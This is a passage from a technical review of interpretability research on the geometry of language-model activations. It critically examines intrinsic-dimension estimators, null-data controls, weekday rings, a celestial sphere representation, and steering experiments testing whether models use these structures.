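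Schulte and Rügamer found a similar explanation using entropy. They calculated −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is each principal component's share of the variance. This entropy is higher when the variance is spread more evenly across directions. It rose and fell across the layers much as the Gride estimates did, in both the language and image models. They conclude that the dimension estimates reflect how variance spreads across linear directions.

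This reading is plausible, and entropy has the advantage of being able to rise without contradicting any theorem. But two curves that both rise and then fall will look alike even if they have different causes. Entropy also ignores how points are arranged within the space they occupy, so the similarity may not hold for every data set. For example, samples from a circle and a filled disc have the same entropy, but the circle's intrinsic dimension is one and the disc's is two.

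### An abstraction phase?

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), Cheng, Doimo and colleagues interpreted the peak differently. Across five language models and three data sets, they found a distinct range of layers with a high estimated dimension. They argue that the model first forms a full linguistic abstraction of its input in these layers. Activations from these layers were the first to work well on other tasks, and they could be used to predict the activations of other models. Models in which this range began earlier also predicted text better.

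In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) found that the estimated dimensions of language models' layers corresponded closely to how well the layers' activations predicted brain responses to language. They report initial evidence that this correspondence comes from how the models combine meanings rather than from next-word prediction.

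If activations from certain layers transfer well to other tasks, that finding holds whether or not Gride measures the true dimension there. Schulte and Rügamer's proof therefore weakens the claim that a manifold gains dimensions in those layers, but not the claim that something important happens there.

The entropy result is a more serious problem, because if entropy identifies the same layers, high intrinsic dimension may not be what makes them useful. The activations might transfer well because they contain more contextual detail, which also spreads the variance. Comparing layers with similar entropy but different Gride estimates would help separate these explanations. The link between an early peak and better text prediction is the hardest to dismiss, because it doesn't depend only on two measures that rise and fall together within one model.

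A single number per layer can also hide differences between parts of the data. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025), Robinson, Dey and Chiang tested individual tokens and rejected the manifold hypothesis for some of them in models including Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. These tokens include "Georgia", "Vladimir" and "Environmental", with *p*-values below 0.001. If the embeddings don't lie on a manifold around those tokens, an average of dimension estimates over the vocabulary isn't the dimension of any single manifold.

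This result concerns the vectors that represent tokens as they enter a model, before any layer has added context. A later layer could still arrange the weekdays in a ring. But the result is a reason not to assume that a manifold exists when using an estimator to find its dimension.

### What newer estimators improve

L2N2, which Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026) introduced in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, uses the same neighbour ratios as TwoNN and Gride but takes the logarithm twice:

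*d̂* = exp(*α* · average of [−log log(*r*ₖ/*r*ⱼ)] + *β*).

The second logarithm limits the influence of very small and very large ratios. Ong and colleagues set *α* and *β* once for each sample size, using Gaussian clouds of known dimension. They prove that the average converges to the right value for any smooth manifold on which the density of points has upper and lower limits. The Levina–Bickel estimator has a similar guarantee but is less accurate in practice, so convergence in an infinite sample is weak evidence that an estimate from a few thousand activations is accurate.

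*IDEST* estimates dimension from the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. If *n* points lie in *d* dimensions, the tree's total length grows in proportion to *n* raised to the power (*d* − 1)/*d*. For a curve, adding points between the existing ones doesn't make the tree longer, so the exponent is zero and *d* is one. This method gave the correct dimension for the evenly spaced helix. It is equivalent to measuring how the total lifetime of connected pieces in persistent homology grows with sample size.

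Ong and colleagues compared these approaches on 24 benchmark shapes with 2,500 points each. They also tested them on a six-dimensional sphere in an 11-dimensional space, with and without noise.

| Estimator | Average error on benchmark shapes | Sphere without noise | Sphere with noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2N2 | 10.0% | 6.10 | 8.48 |
| TwoNN | 11.0% | 5.85 | 10.23 |
| Gride | 11.0% | 5.86 | 10.29 |
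| Levina–Bickel | 16.0% | 5.89 | 8.04 |
| Persistent homology | 12.5% | 5.94 | 8.21 |

L2N2's advantage on the benchmark is small, but it is clearer on spheres of 10 to 40 dimensions, where TwoNN, Gride and Levina–Bickel underestimated the dimension by more as it rose. L2N2 also fails on evenly spaced points, because when both distances are equal, the logarithm of their ratio is zero, and taking a second logarithm makes the estimate infinite.

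The noise results are less reliable for ranking the estimators. With noise of only 0.01, TwoNN's estimate rose to 8.58 while L2N2's stayed at 6.16, although both use the same two neighbours. Nearest neighbours on this sphere are typically about 0.35 apart, so noise of 0.01 per coordinate should hardly change that distance. Ong and colleagues took results for other methods from an earlier survey, so TwoNN and L2N2 may have been tested on different noisy data.

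Other methods try to choose the scale automatically. Facco and colleagues suggested repeating TwoNN on smaller and smaller subsets, which moves the neighbours further apart, and watching how the estimate changes. Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues select suitable neighbourhoods from the data in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2026). The 2024 version of the paper extends this to Gride, with a separate number of neighbours for each point. This could help when activations are crowded in some regions and sparse in others, because a single value of *k* would then cover very different distances.

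Ong and colleagues point out that noise in every direction gives data the same dimension as the space around it, so the question of the data's intrinsic dimension is partly ill-defined. No choice of neighbourhood fully removes this ambiguity. A researcher who calls noisy activations one-dimensional has already decided which variation to treat as noise.

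## Which checks rule out an artefact?

Each check rules out only some explanations of a ring, so the right check depends on which errors could have produced the ring. For a ring of class means, neighbour mixing is a bigger concern than an unlucky random seed.

### Null data

A null data set preserves some properties of the activations and randomizes the rest. If a ring found in the activations also appears in the null data, the preserved properties are enough to produce it. If it doesn't appear, those properties can't be the whole explanation.

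Random vectors are the easiest null to make. A researcher draws seven vectors of 4,096 independent random numbers and runs the same analysis on them. The vectors are almost equidistant, so two principal components hold about a third of the variance, and the labels fall in calendar order only by chance. Comparing real activations with this null rules out shapes that come from the high dimension or the small sample. However, real activations pass this test very easily because they vary much more in some directions than in others. An arc caused by drift along a passage or a ring caused by neighbour mixing would also pass.

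A stricter check is to compare the trained model with an untrained network that has the same architecture, tokenizer and prompts but random weights. Any shape the untrained network produces can't come from training. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) used this check when comparing language models' activations with recordings of brain activity. Models trained on computer code had positive scores, but an untrained network of the same design scored nearly as high. Most of the code models' scores therefore reflect the tokenizer, random features and the readout fitted to the activations. This check can't show whether a trained model has learned a concept or only which words occur together, because an untrained network has learned neither.

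PCA doesn't use order, so shuffling the day labels changes the colours in the plot but leaves every point where it is. This can test whether the points fall in calendar order by chance, but not where the shape came from. For activations from consecutive tokens, a better null shuffles the steps, which are the differences between each activation and the one before it. The researcher puts the steps in random order and adds them up again from the same starting point. The new path has the same start, end and step sizes. If PCA shows the same arc, a running sum of shuffled steps is enough to explain it.

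Using two nulls that keep different properties of the data often helps. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) studied how texts return in bursts to particular directions of meaning. One null used the same word vectors in random order, and the other matched a measure of the text's long-range memory. Neither reproduced the bursts, so neither the geometry of the vocabulary nor that kind of memory is enough to explain them.

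A null can also keep the structure within each condition but break the relations between conditions. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) did this by shuffling the coordinates of the activations, with a separate random shuffle for each of eight conditions. For weekdays, this would keep the distances among Monday's activations but destroy any direction that Monday shares with Tuesday.

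The shuffle can also create differences that have nothing to do with the week. If one coordinate is 100 for every day, it adds nothing to the original distances between days. The shuffle moves that 100 to a different position for each day, which puts the days about 141 units apart. Subtracting the overall average before shuffling prevents this.

### Geometry that also fits nonsense

An instructive use of null data in this field concerns how language models represent categories. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) reported that the vector for a broad concept, such as "animal", is perpendicular to the step from that concept to a narrower one, such as "mammal". It also reported that the members of a category form the corners of a polytope, such as a triangle or tetrahedron. The study used the unembedding vectors of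 Gemma-2B, after a whitening transformation that gives the vectors equal variance in every direction.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the same code on inputs that should not show these patterns:

- They used words for emotions. Joy came out nearly perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.
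- They made up five categories, each containing about 100 unrelated objects. The same right angles and polytopes appeared.
- They replaced the trained unembedding matrix with a random one. The animal categories still formed polytopes.

Whitening explains most of this, because it pushes the token vectors towards being perpendicular. Suppose **a**, **b** and **c** are perpendicular vectors of length 1 for any three words, and **m** is their average. Then **m** · **a** = 1/3 and **m** · **m** = 1/3, so **m** · (**a** − **m**) = 0. The vector for the "category" is perpendicular to the step towards its member, whichever words the researcher chose. (The worked example by Golechha and colleagues adds the three vectors instead of averaging them. The relation fails in that case, but only because of the scaling.)

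Gemma-2B has more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all its token vectors exactly perpendicular. But random directions in 2,048 dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. Random vectors also form polytopes easily, because in so many dimensions a random vector almost never falls inside the shape formed by a few others. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* describes the reported patterns as "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

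Gemma-2B may still represent a hierarchy of concepts, but the test gives the same result whether or not it does. The equivalent control for a weekday ring would insert seven unrelated nouns into the weekday templates. These nouns have no natural order, so the comparison would cover only their distances and explained variance.

### Surrogates that keep means and covariances

Neuroscientists had a similar problem with rotations. When they record many neurons at once, the combined activity often seems to rotate in a plane. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* explains the concern that, with enough dimensions and complexity, a researcher can find such a pattern by chance.

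In 2017, Elsayed and Cunningham proposed a stricter null. The recordings form a three-way table of times, neurons and experimental conditions. The method draws surrogates from the maximum-entropy distribution that matches the table's averages and its covariances between times, between neurons and between conditions, so the surrogates are otherwise as random as possible. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* used three versions, which matched one, two or all three of these sets of covariances.

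If the rotation is stronger in the recordings than in the surrogates, smoothness and simple correlations can't fully explain it. But a failed test may only mean that the data set was too small. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* found rotations in neural activity that were significant against 1,000 surrogates, but they stopped being significant when the researchers kept only as many neurons as they had muscle and movement signals.

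For weekdays, the three sides of the table could be templates, coordinates and days. If the surrogates kept the covariance between days, they would show much the same ring as the activations, because that covariance is close to the matrix of inner products from which PCA computes the plot. A real arrangement of the days would therefore fail the test.

A better null for arrangement keeps the covariance between coordinates but randomizes the positions of the days. It scatters the days within the directions the model uses, which makes it a much stricter test than random vectors. It still can't rule out neighbour mixing, because mixing itself makes some days more similar than others.

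### Do two dimensions form one feature?

A plane can have clear structure even if its two dimensions represent separate things, as latitude and longitude might. Engels and colleagues call a feature **f** reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts **a** and **b** that are either statistically independent or form a mixture, meaning they are never active together. For example, a bell-shaped cloud splits into independent parts, and a model that gives each dog breed its own direction represents the breeds as a mixture.

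Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues defined two scores. The separability index is

*S*(**f**) = min *I*(**a**; **b**),

where *I* is the mutual information, the number of bits that one part reveals about the other, and the minimum is over all rotations. A high score means that no rotation makes the parts independent. The mixture index is

*M*(**f**) = max P(|**v** · **f** + *c*| < *ε*√E[(**v** · **f** + *c*)²]),

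where the maximum is over all directions **v** and offsets *c*. In a plane, this is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. A high score suggests a mixture. They set *ε* to 0.1, estimated *S* by trying 1,000 rotations and counting points in a 40-by-40 grid, and searched for the best band with gradient descent.

In the plane of the second and third principal components, the GPT-2 weekday cluster scored between two artificial features on both separability and mixture. It scored 0.951 bits for separability and 0.475 for mixture, compared with 2.683 and 0.178 for a feature built to be irreducible, and 0.369 and 0.640 for one built to be reducible.

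Engels and colleagues then averaged each index over up to four planes per cluster and ranked all 1,000 clusters by *S* × (1 − *M*). The weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. They also ranked the clusters on each index separately and used the better of the two positions. This put the weekdays 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell to 105th. The researchers had already picked out these three clusters by eye, so the scores support their choice after the fact.

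Neither index tests for a ring or uses the labels. Suppose the seven days are equally common and each forms a tight cluster. On a fine enough grid, a regular heptagon has a separability of 1.95 bits, while seven clusters in random positions usually have about 2.5 bits. By this measure, the random arrangement appears less reducible than the ring.

The scores also depend on the projection. Seven equidistant days have a mixture index of 6/7 in their full six dimensions, because a flat subspace can pass through any six of them. In the plane that shows them as a heptagon, they score only 2/7, the same as a real ring. A real ring in which each day also has a component of its own scores 6/7 in six dimensions, so measuring in all six doesn't distinguish the two cases either.

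The indices are most useful for ruling out a plane that combines two unrelated features. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are purely statistical, and that relaxing them makes the degree of reducibility "possibly subjective".

### Distances and tours in the full space

Distances between class means in the full activation space don't depend on a projection onto any plane. For weekdays, a researcher can calculate all 21 pairwise distances and average them separately for days one, two and three steps apart. The ratio of the three-step average to the one-step average measures how strong the ring is. Private components push this ratio towards 1, as in the earlier seven-point example.

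Noise in the class means also pushes this ratio towards 1, but a researcher can correct for it by splitting the templates into two halves and calculating the class means separately in each. For Monday and Tuesday, the researcher subtracts one mean from the other within each half, then takes the inner product of the two difference vectors. If the noise in the two halves is independent, it cancels on average and leaves the true squared distance. Private components remain, because they are the same in both halves.

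Gupta and colleagues tested the order of the days by finding the shortest tour through the class means. This test rules out a ring that exists only in a projection. The margin over the second-shortest tour is also worth reporting. On a plain circle, the second-shortest tour is 23% longer than the tour in calendar order. With private components of length 3, it is only 1.3% longer, so a little noise could change which tour is shortest.

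The tour also doesn't show whether the days form a ring or an open arc. If they ran from Monday to Sunday along a half circle, the shortest tour would still follow the calendar and then return from Sunday to Monday. That last step would be 3.9 times as long as the others, so the researcher should compare the last step with the rest, as David and Fomin did for their shuffled weeks.

Explained variance should be compared with a null that has the same number of points. Two components explain 33% of the variance for seven equidistant points but 18% for twelve, so the same percentage is stronger evidence of low-dimensional structure for months than for weekdays. The null should also match the spread of the activations, because if nearly all their variance lay in one plane, two components would explain nearly 100% of the variance among any seven random activations.

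Held-out data shows whether the plane comes from noise. A researcher can find the principal components using half of the templates, then project the class means from the other half onto them. If the seven means differ only by noise of equal size in all 4,096 dimensions, the plane will hold about a third of the variance of the means that defined it, but only about 0.05% of the variance of the new means. A ring that also appears in the held-out means isn't noise, although it could still come from something that all the templates share. Leaving out a whole day, as in the earlier test of supervised projections, is a stricter check.

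### Seeds, settings and agreement between methods

Repeating an analysis with other seeds, settings, prompts, layers or models rules out results that depend on one arbitrary choice. Engels and colleagues did this for the clustering step in Mistral 7B. It made little difference whether they linked each autoencoder feature to its two, three or four most similar features. They also varied the minimum similarity for a link. The weekday cluster appeared over a range of cutoffs, although lower cutoffs merged the weekday features into one huge cluster and higher ones broke them apart.

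Such a sweep does not remove errors that come from the data or the method. UMAP's false patches, for example, persisted over 1,000 runs. The repeats also may not be independent. The residual stream carries much of each activation from one layer to the next, so a ring that appears in ten successive layers is much weaker evidence than ten independent findings. Different models also learn from similar text, so they would share any ring that comes from word statistics.

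Retraining a model from a different random seed is a stronger test, but geometry that passes it may still have little to do with the question. In the comparison with brain activity, *Language, Not Code Abstraction* reports that models trained on binary code agreed across seeds almost as well as those trained on English. Yet the binary-code models' activations had only about three effective dimensions, and these models had no advantage in matching the brain data.

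Agreement between two methods is better evidence if they fail in different ways. PCA and UMAP's spectral starting layout both turn a random walk into an arc, and t-SNE and persistent homology with effective resistance both hide the size of the components private to each day. PCA is better paired with full-space distances, which reveal the private components that a PCA plot hides. Neighbour mixing would make both misleading, so each prompt should still contain only one day.

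### Data with a known answer

Calibration means running the whole analysis on artificial data with a known answer. The artificial data should match the real activations in number of classes, examples per class, number of dimensions, and how the noise varies between directions. One version contains a ring of known size, and another places the classes at random positions. Repeating the analysis on many such data sets shows how often it finds a real ring and how often it reports a false one.

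The analysis must include every choice the researcher made, such as picking the clearest pair of components or the best layer. Otherwise the estimated false-positive rate will be too low.

A method that works well on small problems may fail on large ones. Engels and colleagues tested their clustering method on two artificial circles in only ten dimensions, using an autoencoder with 64 features. Success there is weak evidence of how many rings they missed among GPT-2's 25,000 or so features. Adly made better use of calibration, drawing no conclusions from TwoNN's results for a real network after it estimated 18.7 dimensions for one-dimensional data.

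Calibration can't reveal an error if the artificial data leaves out its cause. If the simulated activations for each day are independent, the test will show a low false-positive rate even for a method that easily gives false positives when neighbours mix.

### Keeping only the leading components

One way to check a PCA plot is to test whether the network needs the components it shows. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as their binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The networks' learned vectors for these numbers formed a helix in the first three principal components. Nuclei with similar numbers of protons and neutrons have similar properties, so PCA is likely to produce waves in this kind of data.

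To answer the objection, they kept the first *k* components of the activations, set the others to zero, converted the result back to the original coordinates and ran the rest of the network on it. A fairly small number of components recovered most of the network's accuracy. They argued that accuracy would have fallen a lot if the components were meaningless.

If a network keeps its accuracy when its activations are reduced to their leading components, those components matter to the network, but this doesn't show that the helix the numbers form in them matters. A network that used only the order of the numbers along the first component would also keep its accuracy. A useful control would keep the same components but rearrange the points within them.

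The comparison with phantom oscillations, the waves that PCA produces from smooth data, is more convincing. In one of the networks, the third principal component separated even from odd proton numbers. This pattern changes sign at every step, which is the highest possible frequency, so PCA would rank it last if the data were merely smooth. The pattern also has a physical explanation, since protons and neutrons tend to form pairs.

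The helix appeared only when the networks learned to predict binding energy. The numbers have the same order in every task, so order alone can't explain the helix. But Kitouni and colleagues fitted their helix to the part of the projection that looked most like one, so the quality of the fit is weaker evidence than the comparisons between tasks.

### A sphere of stars

*Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) shows how these checks work together. It reports that language models arrange stars and constellations on a sphere that matches their positions in the night sky, and describes this sphere as the first known example of a curved feature manifold with more than one dimension that doesn't reduce to simpler features.

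One experiment used 85 bright stars, all 88 official constellations and 15 other objects, such as galaxies and nebulae. It put each name into 25 templates, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and took the activation at the last token. Linear regression then predicted each object's position on a unit sphere from the first four or eight principal components.

| Check | What they did | Result |
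|---|---|---|
| Held-out objects | Predicted each object's position from a regression on the others | *R*² of up to 65–85% and median error down to 12–21° in six of seven models |
| Layers and models | Tested every layer of seven models with 32 to 235 billion parameters | Strongest in later layers; much weaker in gpt-oss-120b |
| Other prompts | Used generic templates, such as "X is known for" | *R*² near 0 with eight components and weak with 32 |
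| Flat map | Tested whether distances fit a map with celestial longitude and latitude as its axes | No sign of the longitude axis |
| Three-dimensional map | Compared distance from the sphere's centre with each star's distance from Earth | Weak and inconsistent correlations |

The held-out test makes luck a very unlikely explanation. Constellations cover the whole sky, so when the researchers left out a star, its constellation usually remained in the regression. This overlap makes the test easier, but not enough to explain the scores. Even if the objects counted as only 88 separate places, one per constellation, a regression on eight components would explain about 9% of the variance in random positions. A stricter test would leave out a whole region of the sky and predict every object in it.

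Latitude is almost identical to one of the sphere's coordinates, so Berdnikov and Liokumovich set that shared dimension aside when they compared the flat map with the sphere. The sphere's remaining coordinates still explained the distances between objects, but the map's longitude axis didn't.

The main missing check is a null model for neighbour effects. Each template stops just before the model would name a nearby object, so the activation probably contains a prediction of that name. Objects close together in the sky have similar neighbours, so their predictions would be similar too. A model that had memorized only which objects are near each other could therefore produce a sphere, for the same reason that neighbour mixing produces a ring.

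The near-zero scores for generic prompts fit this explanation. Berdnikov and Liokumovich ask how much of their result comes from word co-occurrence, the explanation Karkada and colleagues give for months and years. They could test this by giving each object a random vector, replacing it with the average of its neighbours' vectors and running the same regression.

The evidence for a sphere rather than a filled ball is also incomplete. An *R*² of 65–85% implies a typical error of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 times the sphere's radius, so many objects could lie well inside it. The researchers found that constellations tend to lie further from the centre than stars, but they didn't test whether objects' distances from the centre vary less than they would in a filled ball.

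They didn't calculate the irreducibility indices either, although they use the definition by Engels and colleagues. The existing procedures for those indices work only in two dimensions, so testing a sphere would need a new version.

The choice of prompts probably raised the scores, because the researchers started with a more varied list, kept the kinds of prompt that performed better, and then reported results on those same prompts. Testing new templates about nearby objects, written after the analysis was fixed, would show how large this effect is.

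The models' answers about the sky are also much more accurate than the sphere in their activations. When asked directly for coordinates, the models that reason before answering placed most stars and other non-constellation objects within 1° of their true positions. gpt-oss-120b did so for more than 70% of them, although its activations showed little of the sphere. Berdnikov and Liokumovich did not test whether changing the activations would change the answers, and they leave open what role the sphere plays in the models.

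## Is the ring continuous, and does the model use it?

To test whether the weekday ring is continuous and whether the model uses it, researchers move activations to different positions on the ring and measure the effect on the output. The main experiments seem to give conflicting results, partly because they change different tokens at different layers.

### Replacing the day on the circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether the circle affects a model's answers to questions such as "Two days from Monday is". They used Mistral 7B, which answers 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B, which answers 29. The intervention had three steps:

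1. Reduce the activations at the day's token to five principal components, and fit a linear probe that sends each day to its place on a circle.
2. Choose a different day. Move the activation to that day's place on the circle, and set everything else in the activation to its average over all the questions.
3. Run the remaining layers and compare the logits (the scores that determine the model's probabilities) for the original answer and the new one.

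In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token.

The circle found by the autoencoder also worked for changing the model's answer. In layer 8 of Mistral, a probe restricted to the autoencoder's plane gave an average logit difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the five-component probe. A negative value means that the new answer scored higher. When the researchers applied the same two probes to layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still worked, with a difference of −2.32, but the five-component probe had no effect.

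These results show that later layers read the identity of the day from the circle, but not that the order of the days matters, since any seven distinct points could identify seven days. A useful control would fit the probe to a circle with the days in scrambled order. If the intervention worked equally well with that probe, its success would not depend on the calendar order.

Replacing the circle usually had more effect than replacing all five principal components, but this comparison isn't fair. The five-component intervention left the rest of the activation unchanged, so the original day could still influence the answer.

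Engels and colleagues also moved Mistral's activations to a grid of positions inside and outside the circle and recorded the model's top answer at each one. The answer depended mainly on the angle. But the top answer is always a single day, so a continuous ring and seven separate states would give much the same results.

The researchers' evidence for continuity was a plot of activations from phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", taken at layer 30 of Mistral and projected onto the plane of the weekday ring. The early phrases fell towards the previous day and the late ones towards the next day. This fits a continuous ring, but the researchers didn't test whether the shifts affect what the model predicts about time.

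### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, steered Llama-3.1-8B along a curve. To build the curve, they gave the model the 49 weekday questions, took the last token's activation at layer 28, and averaged the activations by correct answer. "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both contribute to the mean for Wednesday. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven means. This ring represents the answer, whereas the ring that Engels and colleagues changed represents the day in the question.

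They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. The average outputs for the seven answers also form a loop in calendar order, because most of the probability the model gives to wrong days goes to those near the correct one.

To steer from Monday to Thursday, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation through 50 points along the first curve and averaged the outputs over 16 questions. The probability shifted smoothly from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they used a straight line instead, the probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent, which they call "teleportation".

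They used the Bhattacharyya distance to measure how far the outputs strayed from the output curve. For two distributions *p* and *q*, this distance is −log Σ√(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ), which is zero when they are identical. For weekdays, the total distance was 0.34 when steering along the curve and 0.93 along the line. Months, letters and people's ages gave similar results, and the total was on average 2.8 times lower along the curve.

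Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, searching for activations that would produce the outputs along the output curve. The resulting path followed the activation curve more closely than a straight line did; for weekdays, the *R*² was 0.77 compared with 0.42. They conclude that activations and behaviour share one geometry and that researchers should follow it when steering.

### What a fitted curve guarantees

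Much of this result could appear even if the days' activations were in no particular order. Suppose the mean activations for seven unrelated nouns are all the same distance apart, and moving an activation to a noun's mean makes the model output that noun. A researcher puts the nouns in any order and draws a smooth closed curve through their means in that order. Steering along the curve will produce the nouns in the chosen order because the curve passes through every mean. A straight line from the first noun's mean to the fourth's misses the second and third, so the output will switch directly from the first noun to the fourth.

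The match between distances is no stronger evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation curve and distances along the output curve, compared with 0.89 when they used straight-line distances between activations. In the example with nouns, if the outputs are also equally far apart, each curve consists of seven equal stretches, so distances along the two curves would correlate perfectly whatever order the researcher chose.

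Wurgaft and colleagues recovered the calendar order of the weekdays from the data, by sorting the means by their angle in the first two principal components without using the labels. But repeating the experiment with a curve through the days in scrambled order would show how much of the smooth steering depends on the calendar order.

Averaging over 16 questions could also make the change look smoother than it is. If the answer to each question switched abruptly from Monday to Tuesday at a slightly different point, the average would change gradually. This is probably not the main explanation, because the intervention replaces nearly everything that distinguishes the questions at the last token, so the answers should switch at similar points.

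The choice of layer is a more serious concern. Layer 28 is close to the output, where a small change in the activation translates fairly directly into a small change in the logits. Smooth changes in the logits therefore don't show that earlier layers represent anything between Monday and Tuesday.

### Steps at an early layer

Gupta and colleagues therefore steered much earlier, at the weekday token in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They fitted the same kind of curve through the mean activations for the seven days. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train.", they then moved the activation around the ring in equal steps and measured the response at the final full stop.

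They chose ordinary sentences because questions about weekdays force the model to name a day. In the questions used by Wurgaft and colleagues, the seven weekday tokens together had 73.9% of the next-token probability, compared with 2.1% at the end of the ordinary sentences.

In Llama, the output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 28 instead, the output changed more smoothly. When they steered at layer 2 and followed the response through layers 3 to 31, the contrast between the days and the gaps between them grew with depth.

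A model's output probabilities can change in steps even if the model has no separate states. If the log-odds of Monday against Tuesday fall steadily from 10 to −10 along the path between them, the probability of Monday falls from 90% to 10% within the middle 22% of the path. But this can't fully explain the steps, because Gupta and colleagues also found them in the residual stream, before the model converts logits into probabilities.

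Gupta and colleagues also saw the step pattern with the weekday questions when they steered at the day's token in layer 2, but the output changed smoothly when they steered at the last token in layer 28. The two sets of results are therefore compatible.

### Seven points of low sensitivity

Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity, meaning how much the layer-28 activation changes after a very small change at layer 2. They calculated the Jacobian, the matrix of these rates of change, at 56 angles around the ring and 17 distances from its centre. They used the Frobenius norm to summarize the sensitivity in all directions as a single number.

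In Llama, sensitivity was lowest at the seven days. The regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel. The table shows how many times more sensitive the model was between the days than at them.

| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
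| Random direction perpendicular to the ring's space | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The effect along the ring is large in Llama and Mistral, and it matches the steps. The other effects are much smaller, and nearly absent in GPT-2 XL. This matters because Gupta and colleagues interpret low sensitivity as a sign that the model normally produces that kind of activation. Earlier studies found that small changes to normal activations often have little effect, and that unusual activations are more sensitive. If the positions between days are unusual, sensitivity should rise there in every direction.

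Differences in vector length could explain part of a rise as small as 9%. Transformer layers rescale their inputs to a standard length, which magnifies small changes to short vectors. The point halfway between two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.7 is 8% shorter than either. The fitted curve isn't a straight line between the days, so the figure for it would differ. Comparing points of equal length would be a useful control.

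### Clock times and the angle of the ring

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the time of day moves activations into the gaps between days. They wrote sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}.", using 22 clock times and all seven days. Most of the variation between clock times lay in a direction almost perpendicular (88°) to the ring's plane. Llama therefore represents the time of day, but mostly outside that plane.

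Clock times also moved activations slightly around the ring, in the same direction Engels and colleagues reported. The largest shift was 6.3°, while adjacent days are 44° to 60° apart. If a full day corresponded to the average gap of 51.4°, that shift would represent only about three hours. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

The researchers then tested whether these shifts affect the model's predictions. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they steered the activation at "Wednesday" up to halfway towards the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Steering the same distance off the ring, along the direction that separates early from late, changed the prediction by 1.8 hours one way and 1.1 hours the other.

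This is strong evidence that Llama doesn't use the ring's angle as a clock. An intervention of the same size worked in another direction, so weakness alone doesn't explain the failure. The plot by Engels and colleagues is still correct, but controls with other phrases and a test of the model's predictions remove most of its support for the ring being continuous.

### Uncertainty between two days

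Gupta and colleagues tested whether uncertainty about the day fills the gaps instead. They wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." and varied how strongly each favoured one day. They recorded the activation at the final full stop, where information about both days is available.

As the sentence made the day less certain, activations moved along one day's spoke towards the centre of the ring. For days two steps apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 ring radii, while the angle from the nearest spoke barely changed. When the sentence favoured the other day, between 76% and 95% of the activations lined up with that day's spoke. Gupta and colleagues analysed the two groups separately because their combined average could have fallen near a day between the two days.

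Five other sets of wording, including percentages and odds, gave similar results for days two or three steps apart. The evidence is weaker for neighbouring days, which matter most for continuity, because their spokes are too close together for the groups to separate cleanly. The experiment therefore rules out a smooth path from Monday to Thursday more convincingly than one from Monday to Tuesday.

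### Weekdays in natural text

Gupta and colleagues also looked for intermediate positions in web text. They collected 49,678 passages of 16 tokens that ended in a weekday, used a third of them to find the ring's plane, and analysed the other 32,799. Activations for each day were typically 0.65 ring radii from the day's mean, and adjacent days are only 0.90 radii apart, so the raw plot seems to show many activations between the days.

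Much of this scatter comes from the rest of the passage. For each passage, the researchers made seven versions that differed only in the final day, then subtracted the average of the seven activations from each to remove any shift common to all the days. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, leaving seven distinct clusters.

Subtracting the average of the seven days wouldn't hide a rotation, because their average would stay at the centre if a passage moved them all around the ring by the same angle. The researchers found that passages mostly moved the whole ring without turning it.

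The point halfway between two neighboring days is about 0.45 radii from each. If the remaining scatter is equal in both directions of the plane, it is about 0.16 radii in each direction. The halfway point is then almost three times that far from either day, so few activations are likely to lie there by chance.

However, the passages end with the weekday, so the activation can't reflect any words after it. English often puts the time after the day, as in "Monday night". An activation at "night" might lie between Monday and Tuesday, and this test would miss it. Six of the seven versions of each passage are also artificial, and some will read oddly.

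### How strong is the case for seven states?

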